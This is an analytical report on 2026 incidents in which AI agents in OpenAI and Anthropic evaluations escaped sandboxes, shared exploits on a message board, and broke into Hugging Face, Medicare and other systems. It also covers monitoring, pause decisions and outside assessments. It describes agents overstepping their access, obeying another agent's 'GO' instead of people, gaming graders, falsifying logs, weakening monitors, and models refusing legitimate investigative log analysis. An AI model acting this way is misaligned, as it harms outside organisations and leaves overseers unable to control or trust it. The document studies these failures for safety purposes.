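Hugging Face may not deserve all the credit for ending the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against the company had already dropped by the morning of 12 July, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers identified. The blackouts that Dobson and colleagues studied also levelled off without reaching every line. Developers can't count on this, since longer runs would have given the agents more time.

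During the investigation, Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, but commercial models refused much of the work. The log was full of attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these were Anthropic's models. Nobody had planned for this problem, though a drill could have revealed it with little effort. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

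The agents did less damage than their access allowed. Hugging Face says in its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that the agents reached only five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test. They did not alter any public models. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Forlini that the agents only asked the cloud system to simulate destructive commands, not to run them.

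This restraint is reassuring about these agents' aims, but it was not a safeguard. The agents had administrator access and could change private source code. If they had been looking for something other than test answers, Hugging Face might have lost far more in the same 58 hours.

### Shared services and credentials

OpenAI had introduced Artifactory partly as a safeguard, so that agents could install software without contacting public websites, but it became their main way out. Perrow warned that safeguards can backfire in this way.

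Flaws in Artifactory also defeated two protections, which made this a common-cause failure. OpenAI wanted to isolate agents from the internet and from each other, and it may have thought of these as separate protections. But both depended on Artifactory, because every sandbox could reach it and it could reach the internet.

The message board made the agents tightly coupled. When one agent found a weakness, hundreds of others could use it within hours, whereas without the board only that agent could have used it, and only until its run ended. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. Agents divided up the work, and some took risks to gather information for the rest, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-running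 agent of similar ability could not have done alone.

Discoveries also passed from one model to another. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used it to regain administrator access. Replacing the keys and clearing out old files would have removed this route. But staff did not yet know that anyone had stolen the keys, which shows how failing to detect a problem can also prevent recovery from it.

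OpenAI's two changes to Artifactory illustrate the difference between fixing a fault and removing a hazard. On 5 and 6 July, staff blocked the flaws they knew about and limited the requests that agents could make. Agents regained internet access less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service came online. After 20 July, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment. This interrupted much more work than the earlier repair, which had let researchers resume their evaluations quickly. Before the accident, OpenAI would probably have considered removal too disruptive.

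Other companies' weaknesses also contributed. The agents needed credentials that people had left exposed online, a poorly protected application at Modal, and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's own software. A developer cannot repair all of these, so it can only keep its agents from reaching them.

### Tasks without a solution

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (93%/198 compared with 7%/700).

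Some of these tasks may just be very hard, but Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the weakness the task specifies. An agent with such a task could give up or look for another way in, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to end up on the message board.

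The same thing had happened in training. The agent that left the first note on 12 May needed a file it had no proper way to get. A few days earlier, another agent had attacked Artifactory because its task depended on online documents it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, but it runs so many that some are always broken.

Training made the problem worse. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that agents had become more likely to probe their surroundings for weaknesses as the run went on. Some had received high rewards for doing so. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward.

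OpenAI says that the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July came from a model it had trained while the first board and the forbidden internet access were available. Stopping weeks earlier would have given staff time to repair Artifactory, and might also have produced a model less inclined to look for such routes. Rebuilding a server takes a day, but wiping the message board could not remove what the model had already learned.

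Giving agents an acceptable way to stop seems to be one of the easiest remedies. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Removing every unsolved task from the test would be simpler, but it would also remove the tasks that show whether a new model can do something its predecessors could not. A model rewarded for stopping might learn to call hard tasks impossible. OpenAI could check for this by mixing in hard tasks that it knows have solutions.

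### Safeguards that research did not have

OpenAI's customers use its models with several layers of protection. Classifiers block dangerous requests, standing instructions tell the model to stay within its task, and a second model can review risky actions in the company's programming tool before they happen. The agents in the July accident had none of these. OpenAI had removed some on purpose, because a classifier that blocks hacking would hide how well the model can hack.

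That explains the missing classifiers but not the missing monitors, since a monitor can read an agent's reasoning and alert staff without interfering with the test. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal programming agents this way, but not these evaluations, because it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. Agents with reduced safeguards and instructions to break into software turned out to be at least as risky.

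After the accident, OpenAI measured how often agents tried to compromise its systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and software that customers' versions have. The model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs OpenAI checked. OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary, and it tested its own products. Still, an effect that large suggests OpenAI should try giving agents standing instructions to leave other systems alone during research evaluations.

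### Warnings that never reached the responders

People at OpenAI learned about the message board at least twice before the outage. A team saw agents using it in late May, and responders identified it again on 27 June. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detection and response on 5 and 6 July were not aware of the board or its significance. They saw an intruder with administrator access, a familiar security problem, and handled it in the usual way.

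If they had known about the board, they might have asked why agents were cooperating, what else they had shared and whether they would do it again. Those questions could have delayed the 7 July restart. Each group knew only part of what had happened, much as Vaughan found at NASA. By late June, some staff may also have grown used to agents doing odd things with Artifactory.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, more harshly reads OpenAI's account as showing that a team saw the message board and decided neither to halt the work nor to tell anyone senior. The account itself says only that the team observed the activity, not what the team did next. Perhaps team members reported it to someone who did not act. In either case, the company had no rule that such an observation must reach the people who could stop the run.

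The on-call staff of 27 June are harder to excuse, because they had received the alert, knew its cause and apparently could have stopped the evaluation. But they may have acted reasonably by the standards they were using. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so agents scanning a network may not have looked alarming, and nobody had told the staff when an agent's hacking became an emergency. An aircraft carrier's crew, by contrast, already knows to stop flying when a tool is missing.

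OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its summary, published the same day, says they "should have", which the timeline supports.

### New limits and escalation rules

OpenAI's new research rules are based on the assumption that an agent may defeat any single barrier. Code written by a high-risk agent must now run in a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates it from the physical computer. Separate network limits apply at the sandbox and at the cluster, and OpenAI wants to prevent agents from changing either set. High-risk agents may not access the internet, directly or indirectly, except through a tightly controlled service that supplies stored copies of web pages. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share.

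The overlapping limits will help only if they fail for different reasons. If the same flawed software controls both, or one administrator's password opens both, an agent may get through both at once. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack the barriers regularly, which should reveal some shared weaknesses. But a model from the same family as the agents could overlook the same things they do.

OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning training, as well as all evaluations involving tool use by a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the accident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the monitoring works. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful and expensive AI systems, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI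 aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

On 27 June, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed evidence that the alert was false to continue, and they had just confirmed that it was real. If staff had followed the same rule on 19 July, they would have paused the runs by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the stored secrets. This assumes that OpenAI would have classed both alerts as among the most serious, and that staff could have stopped the runs at once.

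An hour is still too long for some kinds of harm. Hugging Face's secrets were on the message board after 26 minutes, and an agent can delete files much faster. The network limits therefore have to slow agents enough for people to act. OpenAI is also building a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert, and tools to stop every run of a given test, agent or type of work at once. If it finishes both, staff should no longer find a forgotten version of a model still running ten days later.

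OpenAI says it will also define who must respond to misbehaving agents and who has the right to make each decision, including pausing work, isolating systems, telling other companies that the agents may have harmed them, and approving a restart. The right to approve a restart deserves as much attention as the right to stop. Staff stopped the agents' access to Artifactory on 5 July, but the break-in happened because evaluations resumed before anyone understood what the agents had been doing.

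OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use, though the figure varies widely. That is a lot for a company short of chips, and managers may be tempted to exempt work that looks harmless. The accident began with that kind of work. The first agent to leave a note was looking for a protein database.

False alarms could be a bigger burden than the computing cost. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. If the monitor wrongly raised its most serious alert for one agent in 1,000, a batch of 30,000 would produce 30 false alerts, each with a 30-minute deadline, and staff would probably start to dismiss them too quickly. At a rate of one in 100,000, staff would see a false alert in about one batch in three and could reasonably investigate every one.

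By late August 2026, some of these measures were in force and OpenAI was still building others. The accident was one reason for them. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be dangerously good at hacking, and it paused some training while it improved its safeguards. The company told Fortune (2026) that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the accident had made them more urgent.

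### Whether the new monitoring would have worked

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody can directly check a hypothetical claim like this, but it is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", and others called it hacking or said it was unethical.

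However, OpenAI tested its monitors on an accident it had already studied, and it had used what it learned from the investigation to make them better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A good result was therefore likely, and it is little evidence of how well the monitors would catch other kinds. A fairer test would run them on misbehaviour their designers had not seen, mixed with a large amount of ordinary work. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate with its claim, which matters because a monitor that flagged everything would have caught the accident too.

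OpenAI's claim of "more than a day" also allows for a lot of harm before an alert. For example, an alert at 04:00 on 10 July would fit the claim, but by then the agents would have had internet access for over two days and would already have broken into the application at Modal. OpenAI is therefore claiming only that it could have protected Hugging Face. Other companies might still have been harmed.

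An alert also has to lead to action. Staff received one on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and it made no difference. The new monitoring would probably have given OpenAI enough time to act, but the rule about pausing would also have been needed to make sure it did.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. The agents put a lot of effort into making their own logs misleading to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. But Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The falsifications they noticed were in small experiments and easy to spot, and they could not rule out subtler ones. The two statements may refer to different records. Even so, developers should keep the logs their monitors read where agents cannot change them.

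### An alignment failure as well as an escape

Some critics think the attention to sandboxes and alerts misses the main point, which is that the agents chose to do something they had reason to believe was wrong. They call this an alignment failure, meaning that the model's aims differed from those its developer intended. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI treats its problem as "mostly prosaic". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, called the accident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and said it might be the last.

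The agents' reasoning strongly supports these critics. One agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's system when it wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, though no person had authorised it. A better sandbox might have prevented the harm, but it would not have improved the agent's judgement about whom to obey.

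Some agents did refuse. One learned of the attack from the message board, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Another rejected a proposal to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, objecting that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). The models had some relevant scruples, but these were too weak or inconsistent to restrain the group.

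OpenAI lists four kinds of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the accident: cheating for reward, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. It has promised new training for each. But its technical report calls the accident "an outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of events. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own timeline, in which agents built a message board in May, lost it in July and built another within days.

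The critics are also right that containment is much harder when agents are looking for a way out. Suppose that OpenAI runs 10,000 agents and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a new escape route. The chance that none of them succeeds is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000, and a single successful agent could share its route with the others on a message board. If better training or instructions made each agent 100 times less likely to escape, the chance of at least one escape would fall from near certainty to about 10%. That is a bigger improvement than most sandbox patches could achieve, but a 10% chance is still far too high for a developer to do without the sandbox.

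This calculation treats the agents' attempts as independent, but a real model's tendencies might all change together. A developer may also misjudge how well its training has worked, since agents may behave better in a safety test than in ordinary work. OpenAI discovered many of the main model's bad habits only when it reviewed old training runs after the accident. Containment and stop rules don't require staff to predict what a model will try to do, so they are the better protection while those predictions are poor.

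The disagreement matters most for what OpenAI should do after the next warning. If staff see agents using a forbidden message board and treat it only as a leak, they will close the leak and restart, as they did on 7 July. If they also treat it as evidence about the model, they will want to know what the model has learned and whether to continue training it.

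## Reviews of agent logs and decisions to pause training

After OpenAI disclosed the July accident, developers had to ask whether their own agents had already done similar things unnoticed. They could check the transcripts they keep, which record an agent's instructions, its reasoning, the commands it ran and their results. The incidents that were discovered contributed to several decisions to pause training.

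### How a log search works

Anthropic has described its search in the most detail. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the company began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It suspended the evaluations the same day because some seemed to have had internet access. A week later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs (quoted in Willison, 2026).

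Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts for that search, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then read. The first stage makes such a search affordable. If a model could read a transcript for ten cents, reading all of them would cost $48 million, but reading only the flagged ones would cost less than $1 million. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

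When a search finds an incident, staff can confirm it with the organisation whose system the agent entered. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that no incident occurred. Anthropic's filter looked for internet access, so it would probably have missed an agent that deleted a colleague's files inside the company. Finding the four known incidents again is only a modest test of the search, because a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

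Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts could also leave many incidents undetected. If staff read 3,000 of the remaining 472 million and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained one. That still allows for up to about 470,000 incidents. A better test is to plant fake incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds, though the search may still miss kinds of incidents that nobody thought to plant.

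An agent's reasoning can also mislead a model that reads it. Anthropic tested some new monitors on its three July cases, and they would have missed the worst one because the agent's reasoning led them to conclude that the agent was in a simulation. In October OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, which could leave gaps in the records that later searches depend on.

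### What Claude did

All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside company. Claude had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into several accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it tried and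 failed to abort its task.

Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work, so a monitor that alerted staff within an hour could have prevented much of the harm. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that failed, nothing else stopped the agents. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

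In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. Anthropic has since withdrawn that interpretation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says the model reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

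The same method cast doubt on the research model's good behaviour. When researchers restarted that model, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Reviewers can find out fairly quickly what an agent did by searching its logs, but they need experiments to find out why.

### Why counts are not rates

In early September, OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. On 16 September, OpenAI published six new cases of AI misbehaviour and a framework for reporting more. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior,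 vows transparency*, the framework covers, among other things, unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that there were 19 cases by 16 October. In one, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, after reasoning that the owner had effectively abandoned the money. That happened in June, and OpenAI discovered it in September. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

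Three weeks earlier, Mills (2026) had reported a much larger figure in *Scoop*, an Axios article. According to unnamed sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These included escaping sandboxes, creating message boards and trying to bypass monitors. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

The figures of 19 and tens of thousands don't measure how often agents misbehave. The larger one combines successful attempts with failed ones, and real use with tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour. In one test, for instance, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, a rate that would produce more than 10,000 attempts in 700,000 runs. But the tasks in that test were impossible to complete without escaping, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary work.

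What counts as one incident also matters. OpenAI calls the 17,000 wiki posts "the wiki incident", and Anthropic counts four separate attacks on the same company as one incident.

Better searching also raises the number of reported accidents, much as openness about mistakes raised the number of reported errors in Edmondson's hospital teams. If a developer's agents cause half as many accidents in autumn as in spring, but the developer finds 80% of them instead of 10%, it will report four times as many.

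Most of OpenAI's 19 cases date from May or June. Its agents may have behaved worst then, or OpenAI may have searched those months most thoroughly. Recent months also look better than they were, because a September accident might not be discovered until December.

To measure a trend, a developer would have to run the same search on similar work from each period it compares. It should publish the number of runs and separately count attempts, successes and cases of real harm.

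### The Medicare breach

One of the accidents that OpenAI discovered late affected Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending tried and failed to obtain non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked into a portal that publishes Medicare statistics. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information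 or credentials.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the breach at the time. Its security team had a record of it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its public address for reporting security flaws. Staff check that inbox once a day and didn't see the message until the following afternoon.

| Step | Time taken |
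|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | up to 54 days |
| From the internal record to OpenAI's email | at least 29 days |
| From the email to someone at the agency reading it | about 36 hours |
| From the email to the agency confirming the flaw | 5 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office learning of it | 9 days |

OpenAI needed time to search billions of runs, but the month between its record and its email is harder to justify. Services Australia could not repair a flaw it did not know about, and for 83 days anyone else who found the flaw could have used it too. Calling the agency's security team would have been faster than writing to a public inbox. The government then added more than a week of delay.

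Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "unacceptable" (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He described it in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. He also said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Three other government systems may have been affected. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review.

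The breach appears to have done little direct damage, but it came 22 days before agents stole Hugging Face's secrets. If OpenAI had noticed the breach in June, it would have had one more reason to look closely at what its agents were doing.

### Pausing as containment

A pause contains an agent more completely than any other measure while it lasts, because an agent that isn't running can't break into anything. Pausing reinforcement learning also stops a model from learning more harmful behaviors and passing them on to later models. A pause doesn't remove behaviors the model has already learned, and it doesn't affect models that customers are using.

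OpenAI and Anthropic announced four pauses or delays between August and November 2026:

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | the July accident, and signs that its Astra model was dangerously good at hacking | reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and products | stronger isolation, monitoring and evidence of alignment |
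| Anthropic, several weeks, announced 31 August | its July incidents, and one in a British government test | higher-risk reinforcement learning and cybersecurity evaluations | other reinforcement learning | new automatic monitoring, and manual review of some tasks |
| OpenAI, announced in September | apparently, the incidents it was discovering | training of its most capable models | not specified | confidence in "additional safeguards and alignment improvements" |
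| Anthropic, at least six weeks, announced 30 November | no incident, but a higher standard for its next model | pretraining of that model | other research and development | satisfactory progress on safety and security by January |

Each company made these decisions itself. OpenAI had partly committed itself in advance, since its safety policy required a pause if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). A model reaches that level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

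OpenAI lifted the August pause in stages. Immediately after the accident, it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research clusters. It then considered each type of work separately before letting that work resume. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and some smaller experiments were still paused on 1 September.

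Anthropic's August pause was more surprising. In the middle of that month, the company said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Two weeks later, it revealed that it had paused some training for several weeks. The two statements may be compatible, because only the riskier tasks stopped, but outsiders could not have known about the pause until Anthropic announced it.

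### What a pause can achieve

The best evidence that stopping training helps comes from two smaller interventions at Anthropic earlier in the year. In February the company noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had started writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, fixed the tasks and restarted from a checkpoint saved before the model learned these habits.

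In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. Teams had been producing tasks faster than anyone could check them, and a fault had exposed some models' reasoning to the grader. During the freeze, staff found problems in more than 10% of the tasks then in use. Some of these tasks were broken or rewarded cheating. Staff put each faulty task back into use only after fixing it.

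An experiment suggests that such repairs matter. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that models could cheat on. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. It had behaved far less badly before this training. Anthropic chose the worst tasks it had, and another model simulated all the outside systems, so the experiment doesn't show how much the April freeze reduced the risk.

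The freeze did not solve every problem. Anthropic later found that some staff had dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in training longer. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake in June when they let an evaluation continue after an alert.

OpenAI also reported better behaviour after its August pause. It gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the pause may account for little of the difference, because Astra is a different model with different training and OpenAI had worked on some of the improvements for a long time.

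A pause by itself can't repair a model. In August Altman said OpenAI was slowing down because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz concluded from this that either models that had never had access to the agents' message board were misaligned too, or OpenAI had not gone back to earlier versions of its other models.

### Costs and competitors

Pausing training is expensive. OpenAI said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) noted that customers might leave for a competitor with a more capable model.

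Competitors can also catch up during a pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead and its rivals keep going at full speed, it could lose nearly half its lead in a six-week pause. If a less careful company then takes the lead, the pause might increase the overall danger.

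This is a good argument for coordinating pauses, but a weaker one against a company pausing when its own agents are breaking into other people's systems, because a rival's progress doesn't make those agents safer to run. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow development if necessary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

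The vague conditions for restarting are a more serious weakness. In September OpenAI said it would resume training when it was "confident" in its new safeguards. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic can extend its current delay, but only if its own leaders are dissatisfied with the company's progress. Under commercial pressure, leaders may become confident or satisfied too soon. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment.

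Nobody knows in advance how long a repair will take, so a pause shouldn't have a fixed length. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. To make that enforceable, a company could set a test before the pause begins. For example, it could restart training only when its monitors catch at least 295 of 300 planted escape attempts and an outside team has tried for two weeks to get out of the sandbox and failed. Anthropic did something similar in the spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its old job.

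### A delay of two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would slow progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is probably this small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use whatever its researchers have learned in the meantime.

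Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new leading model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of very rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The longer effect is plausible because the wait would apply to every new model. These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development, but they are a reason not to treat the pretraining delay as a significant slowdown.

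The delay could make training safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Amodei's stated aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy. Suppose that a better system for guarding the weights takes five weeks to install. If training starts at once, the old system guards the new model for the first five weeks. With a six-week delay, the better system would be in place before training starts, so a thief would have five fewer weeks to steal the model under weaker protection.

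A year's delay would do little for security if nobody worked on security during that time. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must make wise use of the time" they gain, and Adler told Nolan in September that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out one sign of effort this time: Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

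Measuring the safeguards before and after the delay would be more informative than counting researchers or days. For example, Anthropic could hire a team to try to steal a dummy set of weights in November and again in January. It also has a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the simulated runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. If the company's new training methods don't bring the rate well below 30% by January, it will have a good reason to extend the delay.

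## Outside assessments and rules for reporting accidents

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause, when to resume and how much to tell the public. Outsiders can compare the safety policies that AI companies publish, but they usually need access to a company to find out whether its policies work.

### Grading published policies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, used company documents, news reports, other groups' research and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies returned. It gathered evidence up to 3 June, about five weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that they could weight as they saw fit.

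Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades provide little information about how a company would handle an accident. The company's response to past incidents is one of nine indicators in an area that also covers military work and watermarks. Its record of reporting serious incidents to governments is one of ten indicators in another area, which also includes answering the institute's survey and endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The institute does not publish a separate grade for incident response or incident reporting.

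The experts' comments are more useful. They objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. A company can settle both points by publishing a clear rule on who has the authority to order a stop.

Documents are weaker evidence about monitoring. The institute found public plans for monitoring internal use at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and a related promise at Meta, but none at the other five companies. OpenAI's plan for its internal coding agents was the most concrete, but that monitoring did not cover the evaluation behind the July accident. An outsider who read the plan could easily have expected OpenAI to notice what its agents were doing.

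The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, and that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to document.

### Whistleblowing and staff surveys

The institute also scored whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, most of them from international standards. The table gives average scores for the four highest-scoring companies.

| Part of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
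|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to report a concern | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigation of reports | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Concerns specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

None of the nine companies scored a point for measuring whether its system works, for example by tracking how long investigations take or how often managers retaliate. The institute gave a zero where it had no information, so some companies may measure these things privately. Anthropic, for instance, scored zero on whether it gives whistleblowers feedback within three months, yet California requires monthly updates for staff who report a catastrophic danger through a developer's anonymous channel.

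A company with a good policy can also treat people badly. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. They found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies either.

The institute's own survey went to companies, so it can't show what employees think. Asking staff directly would give better evidence. The institute suggests that companies run an anonymous survey and aim for at least 70% of staff to agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

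The response rate matters a lot in such a survey. If 60% of staff answer and 80% of those agree, the company appears to have passed. But the true share could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, depending on how the rest would have answered, and frightened staff may be the least likely to respond. A company should publish the response rate with the result, and give separate results for the teams that run training and evaluations.

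### Testing safeguards from inside

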